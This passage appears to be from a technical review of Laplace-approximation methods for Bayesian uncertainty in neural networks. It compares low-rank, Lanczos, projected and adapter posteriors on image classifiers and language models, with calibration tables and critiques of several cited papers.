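*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* lets the weights vary only along the directions of highest curvature in the GGN, instead of fixing individual weights. This gives a low-rank covariance. The method finds these directions by repeated matrix–vector products, without storing the matrix, and adds more directions, up to 50, until the intervals contain the desired share of held-out outcomes.

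On a one-dimensional regression, linearised predictions reached that limit but still covered too few outcomes. Their 95 per cent intervals contained about 75 per cent of outcomes with 100 training examples and 40 per cent with 1,000. Discarded directions explain only part of this shortfall. As the paper describes them, the intervals include uncertainty from the weights but not observation noise, so even an exact posterior's intervals would cover fewer noisy outcomes as the training data grew.

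The paper's remedy is to average the loss over the training examples instead of summing it, which keeps the posterior wide however many examples there are. With the averaged loss, two directions were enough for 90 per cent coverage in the regression, compared with 31 for 50 examples and 43 for 1,000 under the summed loss. On a data set of concrete strengths, three directions were enough with the averaged loss, while 50 directions with the summed loss covered about 60 per cent.

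Averaging the loss widens the posterior along the directions that the data constrain best and adds no variance elsewhere. In the three-weight example, dividing the data curvature by 35 raises the variance along (1, 1, 1) from 0.01 to 0.26, but a posterior restricted to that direction still has zero variance along the other two. The average coverage can therefore be right even when the pattern of uncertainty across directions is worse than before.

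Widening those directions can also damage the model. The paper applied the method to a network of 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With fixed weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. With the averaged loss, 6,863 were valid when the weights varied along one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. With the summed loss, about 8,700 were valid, but the distribution of molecules was almost unchanged.

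### Estimating the variance that truncation loses

The Lanczos algorithm approximates the inverse of a matrix using only products of that matrix with vectors. Starting from one vector, it repeatedly multiplies by the precision matrix $P$ and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After $m$ steps it has $m$ directions, the columns of $Q_m$, and a small matrix $T_m = Q_m^\top P\, Q_m$, which is easy to invert. The usual approximation to the covariance is $Q_m T_m^{-1} Q_m^\top$.

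This covariance comes from fixing every direction outside the explored ones, just as a subnetwork approximation fixes every weight outside the chosen ones. The variance is therefore zero outside the explored directions, and it can be too small even within them because it is a conditional variance.

Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, compute the interaction between explored and unexplored directions from the leftover vector of the last Lanczos step. They then spread the remaining variance evenly over the unexplored directions to match an estimate of the total variance. To get that estimate, they draw random vectors, remove the part of each that lies in the explored directions, and run a short Lanczos process from what remains.

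In the three-weight example, a single step starting at (1, 1, 1) gives variances of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.60. Their total is exact, but the variance is too large by a factor of 3 in the weakly constrained direction and too small by a factor of 1.7 in the open one.

The table compares methods on a FashionMNIST classifier with 11,878 weights, small enough that its full covariance can be computed. The subspace methods use 1,000 dimensions.

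| Posterior | Test NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.261 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork of the largest weights | 0.258 | 0.025 |
| Subspace, with prior variance outside it | 0.351 | 0.114 |
| KFAC | 0.260 | 0.026 |
| Diagonal | 0.254 | 0.015 |
| Lanczos with the correction | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Full covariance | 0.250 | 0.015 |

The corrected Lanczos covariance matches the full covariance. The subnetwork achieves only about a quarter of the full covariance's improvement in NLL, though this version chose weights by absolute size rather than variance.

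The diagonal also did well, with an ECE as low as the full covariance's. A diagonal or KFAC posterior has some variance in every direction, so Fifen and colleagues' statement that the common simplifications give zero variance to the directions they discard is true of low-rank covariances but not of these two. The network also has fewer weights than the 50,000 training images, which limits how much excess variance the diagonal can accumulate. Standard errors of about 0.003 in the NLL make the gap between the diagonal and the full covariance uncertain.

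Adding the prior variance outside the subspace did far more harm than leaving it out. The subspace in that test contained the directions with the most predictive variance, so it probably excluded some steep directions, which then received the full prior variance.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 672,890 weights, the same shortcut worked well. With a 20-dimensional subspace, the NLL was 0.361 with the prior variance added, 0.364 with the Lanczos correction and 0.376 with neither, and the standard errors were about 0.015 to 0.018. Fifen and colleagues computed the curvature from 200 training images and scaled it up, so it can be nonzero in at most 1,800 directions. That is 0.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 network's directions but up to 15 per cent of the smaller network's, which may explain why the prior variance was a good guess only for the CIFAR-10 network.

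The correction requires more computation than a diagonal approximation. It takes 370 matrix–vector products with 100 Lanczos steps, ten random vectors run for 20 steps each, one further run of 20 steps and 50 iterations of a linear solver. On the full data set, each product requires a forward and backward pass over every example.

### A posterior with no variance on the training inputs

*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) instead discards the directions in which the GGN has curvature. Its projected posterior has zero variance in those directions and keeps the prior variance in all the others. Steps in these other directions leave the linearised training outputs unchanged, so the variance on the training inputs is zero. In the three-weight example, the variances are 0, 0 and 1.0.

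Sampling starts with a random vector from the prior and removes every component that would change a training prediction. Doing this in one step for 50,000 examples and ten classes would require inverting a matrix with 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries. Miani and colleagues instead go through the data in small batches, removing the components that affect each batch in turn. Suppose the random vector is (3, 1, −1). Removing its component along (1, 1, 1) leaves (2, 0, −2), and then removing the component along (1, −1, 0) leaves (1, 1, −2), the open direction. One pass is enough here because the two kinds of input are at right angles. In general, removing the components for one batch brings back some of those removed for earlier batches, so the procedure repeats until the vector stops changing. Each pass takes about as much computation as an epoch of training.

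The approximation is more accurate when the posterior variance in the constrained directions is closer to zero. Miani and colleagues prove that its covariance differs from the full Laplace covariance by at most $1/(\tau+\delta)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest nonzero curvature. In the example this limit is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, which equals the variance the method loses along (1, −1, 0). Only two noisy examples constrain that direction, so the method's estimate of zero variance is overconfident. Miani and colleagues say that the method's use on noisy data remains unresolved.

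The evidence also gives a simple formula for the prior precision, the number of constrained directions divided by $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, though the paper prints the reciprocal. Setting the prior precision this way only changes the scale of the linearised variance.

On four image data sets, the projected posterior had the same accuracy and NLL as the MAP network to three decimals. The diagonal did much worse on FashionMNIST, with an accuracy of 85.5 per cent against 89.7, an average confidence of 73.5 per cent and an NLL of 0.92 against 0.33. It was therefore clearly underconfident. (The paper's ECE values can't be right, since it lists 0.787 for a 97.7 per cent accurate network with an average confidence of 98.1 per cent.)

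The projected posterior removes the diagonal's underconfidence on familiar images, but because it matches the MAP network, it also keeps any overconfidence the MAP network has on them. On CIFAR-10, both had an average confidence of 95.2 per cent and an accuracy of 89.4 per cent.

Its advantage is in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Miani and colleagues trained a network with four million weights on photographs of faces, leaving out certain kinds of face, and tested whether the uncertainty was higher on those faces and on photographs of food. The table gives the AUROC.

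| Method | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Linearised Laplace, computed with Lanczos | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projected posterior | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The diagonal approximation performed close to chance on the faces. Ordinary linearised Laplace came within about 0.02 of the projected posterior on every test, so restoring correlations accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

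The memory needed to store the inverses grows with the square of the number of outputs, so Miani and colleagues also offer a version for models with many outputs. It preserves each training example's loss instead of all its outputs, so it constrains only one direction per example, the gradient of that loss. These gradients make up the empirical Fisher. On ImageNet, this version lowered the ECE from 0.136 to 0.107, but it raised the NLL from 1.36 to 1.43 and reduced accuracy by a percentage point. On MNIST, the NLL rose from 0.08 to 1.23.

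### Refitting with the prediction added

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid a distribution over weights altogether. To find how probable an outcome $y$ is at a new input, they add the pair to the training data and compare the Laplace evidence with and without it:

$$\log p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) - \mathcal{L}_+(\theta_+) - \tfrac12 \log\frac{\det H_+}{\det H},$$

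where the plus sign marks the loss, the minimum and the Hessian after adding the pair.

In linear regression this is exact if one refits for every candidate outcome. In the one-weight regression at the start of the report, the prediction at $x=5$ is 4.0 and the correct variance is 1.25. Adding an outcome at distance $t$ from 4.0 and refitting raises the loss by $t^2/2.5$, which corresponds to that variance. But the printed algorithm refits only once, on the network's own prediction. In this regression that point lies on the fitted line, so refitting changes nothing.

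A faster version, ASSLA, skips the refit for every model. The loss then rises by $t^2/0.5$, which corresponds to a variance of 0.25, from the noise alone. In an ordinary regression, the determinants don't depend on the outcome, so they can't restore the missing epistemic variance.

This may explain the results on a simulated regression with varying noise. ASSLA's nominal 95 per cent intervals covered 76 per cent of outcomes with diagonal, KFAC and full curvature alike. Ordinary Laplace covered 100 per cent with all three. The refitting version covered between 88 and 92 per cent.

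ASSLA had a lower NLL than ordinary Laplace on seven of eight real data sets. On the eighth, a data set on liver disorders, ASSLA's 95 per cent intervals covered 49 per cent of outcomes, against 91 per cent for ordinary Laplace. The Laplace baseline may have been easy to beat. Its NLL on the other seven was between 0.92 and 1.06, and 0.92 is the NLL of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 centred on the true value. Rodemann and colleagues had scaled the targets to a standard deviation of 1, so the baseline seems to have assumed noise as large as the spread of the data. A better noise estimate could have produced much of the improvement without any change to the covariance.

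Rodemann and colleagues used the refitting version only on data sets with fewer than 500 examples, or on samples of 50, because of the computation it takes.

### Memory and failures compared

The memory figures below are for a ten-class classifier with 10⁷ weights in ten square layers and 50,000 training examples, at four bytes per number. The projected posterior uses batches of 32.

| Method | Memory | What it keeps | Known failure |
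|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 40 MB | Exact diagonal of the precision | Too much variance on the training data on average, too little in open directions |
| KFAC with corrected eigenvalues and diagonal | 160 MB | Correlations within layers, exact diagonal | No correlations between layers |
| Subnetwork of 10,000 weights | 400 MB | All correlations among the chosen weights | Too little variance wherever the fixed weights matter |
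| Active subspace of 3 directions | 120 MB | Steepest directions | Zero variance everywhere else |
| Low-rank precision plus prior, 100 directions | 4 GB | Steepest directions and the prior | Too much variance in moderately constrained directions |
| Lanczos with correction, 100 steps | 4 GB | Explored directions and the total variance | Same variance for all unexplored directions |
| Projected posterior | 680 MB | Directions that leave training predictions unchanged | Zero variance where noisy data constrain the weights; keeps the MAP network's overconfidence |
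| Self-supervised Laplace | Depends on the curvature used | Change in fit after adding a prediction | Mostly noise variance unless one refits for each outcome |

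## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The two errors of a diagonal approximation also occur in language models, though fewer experiments have measured them there than in image classifiers. The Laplace formula also needs the curvature of the loss on the training data, and people who use a language model rarely have that data. This problem did not arise in the image experiments.

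### Why the posterior covers only an adapter

A diagonal posterior is feasible for a model with 7 billion weights, since it takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The linearised predictive is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), the Jacobian for a single next-token prediction has 2.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about 900 terabytes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem much smaller. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

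$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a layer with $d$ inputs and $n$ outputs, $A$ has size $r \times d$ and $B$ has size $n \times r$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 8. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and its rank-8 adapter has 65,536. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, rank-8 adapters on two matrices per layer have about 4.2 million weights, 0.06 per cent as many as the model itself.

Laplace-LoRA, the 2024 method of Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, puts a posterior on these adapter weights alone. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

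1. Fine-tune the adapter on the new task in the usual way, and take the result as the centre of the posterior.
2. Estimate the Fisher of the adapter weights on the fine-tuning data, with one Kronecker product for each $A$ and each $B$.
3. Add the prior precision and invert, which gives the covariance $\Sigma$.
4. For a new question, compute the logits of the possible answers and their Jacobian $J$ with respect to the adapter weights, which give the linearised predictive.
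5. Draw sets of logits from that small Gaussian, apply the softmax to each set and average the probabilities.

For a question with four possible answers, step 4 takes four backward passes and produces a 67-megabyte Jacobian. Over the whole vocabulary, the same step would take 32,000 passes and about 540 gigabytes for every token. This may be why the Laplace-LoRA experiments use tasks with a few fixed answers instead of free text.

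The Kronecker factors must also be approximated. The matrix $A$ has 4,096 inputs, so its input factor has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, as many as the weight matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid. Laplace-LoRA therefore stores the large factors in low-rank form. Storing ten directions for each would take about 5.3 million numbers in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 4.2 million for a diagonal, so memory is again a weak reason to prefer the diagonal.

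An adapter also has the same structure as the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. Raising every entry of $A$ by 1 per cent and lowering every entry of $B$ by 1 per cent leaves their product almost unchanged. A posterior with separate blocks for $A$ and $B$, whether Kronecker or diagonal, can't represent that trade-off.

The adapter posterior measures the uncertainty about the adapter weights that remains after fine-tuning. It does not include uncertainty about the pretrained weights, which hold most of what the model has learned.

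### The fine-tuned model starts out overconfident

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reprints Yang and colleagues' results for LLaMA2-7B on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. In the table below, ECE is in percent, and the last column is the 4.2 million adapter weights divided by the number of training questions.

| Task | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, fine-tuned | NLL, Laplace-LoRA | Adapter weights per question |
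|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 850 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 1,900 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 0.88 | 3,700 |

Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. On ARC-Challenge the fine-tuned model answered 66.3 per cent of questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 31.0 means its average confidence was about 97 per cent.

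Most of the image classifiers in the earlier comparisons started with an ECE of a few per cent, and extra variance on familiar inputs could only make them underconfident. A fine-tuned language model starts out much more overconfident, so the diagonal approximation's excess variance near the data may do less harm, or even help.

These posteriors are rarely centred on a minimum of the regularised loss. Samplawski and colleagues start from an adapter trained without weight decay. For LLaMA2-7B, Dubovik and colleagues fit the posterior after epoch 5 of a 10-epoch run. They then found that choosing the checkpoint more carefully lowered the ECE from 6.0 to 4.3 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 6.6 to 5.5 per cent on ARC-Easy. These reductions are as large as many of the differences between Bayesian methods.

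### Diagonal against Kronecker in adapters

Dubovik and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two covariances in language models. They insert a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ between the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that $W = W_0 + ARB$. They set $A$ and $B$ from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the pretrained weights and train only $R$. The posterior therefore covers only $r^2$ parameters per weight matrix. They use linearised predictions with both covariances and choose a prior precision for each by maximising the evidence.

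| LLaMA2-7B task and size of $R$ | Uncertain weights per training question | ECE, diagonal | ECE, Kronecker | NLL, diagonal | NLL, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 32 × 32 | about 100 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| ARC-Easy, 64 × 64 | about 400 | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.572 | 0.531 |
| OpenBookQA, 32 × 32 | about 45 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| OpenBookQA, 64 × 64 | about 185 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.652 | 0.652 |

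The diagonal's disadvantage in ECE grew with the number of weights on both tasks, as the calculations for linear regression would suggest. (The third row is the least reliable, because accuracy there had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, so at least one run probably failed.)

The diagonal approximation was probably underconfident on ARC-Easy. With the larger $R$, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.106 in another set of runs, and the diagonal's was higher, at 0.133. Averaging over logits tends to lower confidence, so the diagonal more likely lowered it too far than made an overconfident model more overconfident.

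On RoBERTa-large, an older text classifier, the two covariances gave nearly equal ECE, with no gap reaching 0.02. The posterior covered only 6,000 or 25,000 weights. The Kronecker version usually had the lower ECE on two small tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence implies another, while the diagonal version's was slightly lower on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

Dubovik and colleagues conclude that the Kronecker covariance is generally a little better, especially when $A$ and $B$ come from a poor choice of directions. Their LLaMA2 results don't support the claim about poor directions. When the directions were random or taken from cosine waves, the diagonal had the lower NLL in all eight comparisons. Those models were poor anyway, with accuracies around 40 per cent on ARC-Easy, compared with 82 per cent when the directions came from the SVD. The diagonal and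 Kronecker curvatures also came from two different software packages, so a difference in conventions could account for some of the gap.

As with any square layer, the Kronecker factors take twice the diagonal's storage, which at $r = 64$ means 1.8 million numbers for the whole model against 0.9 million. (The paper's text gives $r^4$ numbers per layer, which is the size of the full block, but its own parameter counts match two $r \times r$ factors.)

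Another of their experiments removes correlations using SWAG, a method that builds a Gaussian from the weights visited late in training. SWAG stores the variance of each weight plus a few directions of joint variation. Calibration on CoLA and the paraphrase task held up with as few as two of these directions but became much worse without any. The SWAG diagonal holds each weight's own variance instead of the inverse of its precision. In the two-weight regression, that choice gave about 34 times too much variance on the training set, so it is unsurprising that calibration became much worse here.

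Covering fewer weights worked about as well as it did in image classifiers. Dubovik and colleagues trained all three matrices at rank 8 but kept the posterior on $R$ alone, which covered only 4,096 weights in the whole of LLaMA2-7B. The ECE on ARC-Easy fell from 12.4 to 4.6 per cent, slightly better than Laplace-LoRA's 5.4. On OpenBookQA it fell only to 10.1 per cent, against 6.4 for Laplace-LoRA.

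Higher uncertainty again did little to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Dubovik and colleagues fine-tuned the SWAG version on CoLA and then tested it on paraphrase pairs and film reviews. Its average entropy on these unfamiliar texts was two to three times that of the same adapter without a posterior. Adding the posterior raised the AUROC for telling them from CoLA sentences from 0.70 to 0.73 on the paraphrases but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 on the reviews. The epistemic part of the entropy alone gave AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.64.

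### A diagonal posterior for text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and search engines compare these vectors to match questions with documents. In *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025) put a diagonal Laplace posterior on the last layer of three public embedding models. Each vector then becomes a Gaussian, so the similarity score $s$ between two texts has a variance $\sigma_s^2$. They use the probit factor to shrink the score to $s/\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_s^2/8}$.

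On a yes-or-no task built from web-search questions, the posterior lowered the ECE of the three models from 0.063 to 0.036, from 0.067 to 0.042 and from 0.077 to 0.043. Lim and colleagues report that calibration changed little with the covariance structure or the number of layers in the posterior. Similarly, the diagonal and KFAC gave nearly the same confidence for the last-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

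They also use the variances to average the three models, giving each model a weight proportional to $e^{-v/T}$, where $v$ is the total variance of its vector for the query and $T$ is a constant. In a test with 100 queries in each of four languages, using models that specialise in different languages, this weighting scored 59.7 on a standard measure of search quality, compared with 48.5 for equal weights, so the variances must contain some information about which model suits a query.

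Unlike a ranking within one model, this use depends on the scale of the covariance. For example, with $T = 0.1$, two models with total variances of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a convention in the code made the first model's variances three times too large, the weights would swap.

### Simpler methods are hard to beat

Samplawski and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with other Bayesian adapters on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, using sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their Laplace version uses KFAC, so the results are not direct evidence about a diagonal approximation. The table shows ECE for the two smallest models, averaged over four training runs.

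| Model and task | Fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, ARC-Easy | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 billion, ARC-Challenge | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 billion, OpenBookQA | 0.209 | 0.056 | 0.122 | 0.052 |
| 1.7 billion, ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 1.7 billion, ARC-Challenge | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.183 | 0.072 |
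| 1.7 billion, OpenBookQA | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA in five of the six rows. On ARC-Easy with the larger model, Laplace-LoRA's ECE was 0.159, almost double that of the plain fine-tuned model. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy there was 90.0 per cent, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.100 of its ECE, and at least 0.059 must come from underconfidence. A Kronecker posterior can therefore overcorrect in a language model, as a full posterior did on the small digits data.

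BLoB uses variational inference during fine-tuning to fit a Gaussian with independent weights to the matrix $A$. It had the lowest ECE in four of the six rows, which matches the earlier result for refined diagonal posteriors. However, BLoB also changes the trained adapter and usually made it slightly more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variances.

The usual test tasks may be too easy to separate the methods. In one example from Samplawski and colleagues, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, which left little uncertainty for any adapter to capture. On Winogrande, a set of sentence puzzles with two possible answers, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1 to 76.0 per cent, but the NLL worsened from 1.66 to 2.61, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer equal probability.

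When an 8-billion-weight model was trained on between 160 and 10,234 Winogrande puzzles, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than the point estimates with few examples. With the largest set, all the methods performed similarly, as one would expect, because more data would narrow a well-behaved posterior.

Two other tests favored the Bayesian methods more, though Laplace less clearly. In the first, the researchers added heavy noise to radiology images and looked at the questions a model then got wrong. The plain fine-tuned adapter stayed confident on these, while the Bayesian ones, including Laplace, were much less confident. Temperature scaling was competitive here too. In the second, each method chose which examples to label, ten at a time, for a task of matching plots to formulas. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than the point estimates. Samplawski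 and colleagues suspect that Laplace fell short because a few dozen examples gave too poor an estimate of the curvature.

Laplace-LoRA also used far more memory than any other method at prediction time, and the gap grew with model size. This is probably because linearised predictions need gradients, which means storing the model's intermediate results for a backward pass, while the other methods only run the model forwards.

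### Curvature from substitute text

Whoever fine-tunes an adapter usually has its training data. Computing a posterior over the pretrained weights requires the pretraining data, which developers seldom release, even when they release the weights. Without those data, researchers have to compute the curvature on other text.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than using no curvature at all. Let $g$ be the gradient of a predicted probability, $\Sigma$ the correct covariance and $S$ any diagonal substitute. The error in the variance is

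$$g^\top\Sigma g - g^\top S g = \sum_{i\neq j} g_i\,\Sigma_{ij}\,g_j + \sum_i g_i^2\,(\Sigma_{ii}-S_{ii}).$$

The first sum measures the error from ignoring correlations, and it is the same for every diagonal $S$. The second depends on how the variances were chosen. Weights used heavily on the substitute text get high curvature and low variance, and weights not used on it keep the prior variance. Setting every $S_{ii}$ to 1 is also wrong, but that error doesn't depend on the choice of text.

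Suppose a model has one weight for chemistry and one for law, and its training data contained 100 examples of each subject, each adding a curvature of 1 to its weight. With a prior precision of 1, both weights have a variance of 1/101. If we instead compute the curvature on 100 chemistry texts, the chemistry weight still has a variance of 1/101, but the law weight has a variance of 1. Legal questions then look 101 times as uncertain as chemical ones, although the model learned both subjects equally well. Giving both weights the same variance would yield the correct ratio of 1.

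The same example also shows the weakness of equal variances. If the training data had contained no law, the true ratio would be 101. The chemistry texts would give that ratio, but equal variances would still give 1. Equal variances avoid a false difference between topics by ruling out any difference that comes from the amount of training data, but epistemic uncertainty is mainly supposed to measure that difference, and only the gradient can still separate the two topics.

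Grünefeld and colleagues first tested for the problem in classifiers with 1,185 weights and two inputs. They computed the empirical Fisher on just the top or bottom half of the training points. For two classes arranged in rings, the average uncertainty in the top half of the plane was 5 per cent of that in the bottom half when they used the top points, and 19 times that in the bottom half when they used the bottom points. With equal variances, the ratio of top to bottom was 1.06.

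Their larger test used DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort posts from internet newsgroups into 20 categories. They put a Laplace posterior on its last layer, computed the empirical Fisher from 200 posts at a time, and compared each covariance with a reference that pooled all the posts. The rank correlation measures how well each version ordered 200 test posts. The last column measures how unevenly each version distorted uncertainty across topics, so a version wrong only by a constant factor would score zero.

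| Source of the covariance | Rank correlation with the reference | Unevenness across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| Equal variances | 0.979 | 0.21 |
| Science posts only | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Recreation posts only | 0.946 | 0.40 |
| Computing posts only | 0.928 | 0.60 |
| Politics and religion posts only | 0.920 | 0.57 |

Each covariance estimated from one topic lowered the uncertainty most on that topic. When the covariance came from computing posts, the uncertainty relative to the reference was 0.28 times its average level on computing posts and 1.88 times on politics and religion. Mixing topics did not reliably even out the uncertainty. Only three of the ten mixtures of two or three topics spread it more evenly across topics than equal variances did, and one mixture of three was almost as uneven as a single topic.

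A representative sample of only 200 posts did better than equal variances on both measures, so the case for equal variances holds only when no such sample is available. The set-up also favoured equal variances. An empirical Fisher from 200 posts has curvature in at most 200 of the layer's 15,380 directions, and even the pooled reference probably had curvature in no more than about 1,000. Every covariance in the table therefore probably keeps the prior's equal variances in about nine tenths of the directions. The rank correlations are all above 0.9, which is consistent with these shared variances and with the strong effect of the predicted probability on such scores.

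### Does the right covariance become uniform in large models?

Grünefeld and colleagues go further and argue that even the correct covariance of a very large model is close to uniform. The curvature of a trained network has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, so the prior precision dominates in most directions. They cite work on language models in which the constant added to the curvature dominated it. They also cite Laplace Redux as finding that diagonal approximations often match richer ones, although Daxberger and colleagues advised against the diagonal in that paper.

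Whether the prior dominates depends on the amount of data, because the curvature is a sum over all of it. Curvature computed on a few thousand passages therefore has to be scaled up to the size of the training set. Meta trained LLaMA2 on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 for every weight of the 7-billion-weight version. In the ring experiment, equal variances matched the true posterior again only when the weights outnumbered the training examples, whereas a pretrained language model has more training tokens than weights. Tokens in a passage carry overlapping information, so the token count exaggerates the number of constrained directions, but small overparameterised classifiers are still weak evidence about large language models.

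When the experiment was extended to 67 million weights, the rank correlation stayed above 0.96. Accurate sampling was no longer feasible at that size, so the reference was a mean-field variational posterior fitted to 4,000 examples. A mean-field posterior, which treats the weights as independent, tends to fall back to its prior when weights far outnumber examples, and the prior has equal variances. Good agreement was therefore likely even if the true posterior's variances are not equal.

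### Can weight uncertainty detect factual errors?

For an answer of several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. The epistemic score is the squared length of that average's gradient, and the aleatoric score is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tokens. Because of the averaging, an uncertain token counts for less in a longer answer. One token at 50 per cent among nine at 99 per cent gives an aleatoric score of 0.034, while the same token among 49 at 99 per cent gives 0.015.

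They tested whether these scores separate four language models' right answers from their wrong ones. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers facts, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
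| Aleatoric score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient norm (epistemic) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient norm and aleatoric score combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined score was the best on TruthfulQA, but at 0.63 it was still much closer to guessing than to perfect separation. According to the paper's abstract, the combined score falls to near chance on TriviaQA, but in the results it scored 0.61, and only the gradient norm alone was near chance, at 0.52.

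Grünefeld and colleagues read the contrast between the two benchmarks as evidence that weight uncertainty helps when plausible answers to a question conflict. The scores barely support this, since the gradient norm rose by 0.03 between the benchmarks and had a standard deviation of 0.07 on each. The model's own estimate changed much more, falling from 0.69 to 0.55 on questions chosen to exploit popular beliefs. Adding the gradient norm to the aleatoric score did raise its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.63.

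Even a perfect posterior may do little to detect a language model's wrong answers, because weight uncertainty measures whether other weight settings that fit the training data would answer differently. If a false claim appears thousands of times in the training text, those settings agree on it, and the posterior is narrow around the wrong answer. More text of the same kind would make it narrower. Weight uncertainty is more likely to help with a wrong answer about an obscure person, because few passages constrain that answer and different weight settings could answer differently. To detect this, the posterior must reflect how often the training text covered each subject, which a posterior with equal variances does not. The near-chance result on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence about how a posterior with the correct covariance would perform.

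The method is also limited because assuming equal variances leaves an unknown scale for each model. This scale doesn't affect the ranking of answers from the same model, but it does affect comparisons between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the scores of three models and applied it to a fourth. The classifier did no better than chance, and in some cases a larger gradient norm was associated with wrong answers in one model and right answers in another. They conclude that the scores currently vary too much between models and runs to be used for judging individual answers.

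Laplace-LoRA doesn't fill this gap, because its posterior treats the pretrained weights as known. Its lower confidence on science questions corrects the overconfidence that fine-tuning introduced. If the pretrained model has stored a false fact that the fine-tuning data don't cover, there is no particular reason to expect the adapter's variance to be larger on questions about that fact than on other questions.
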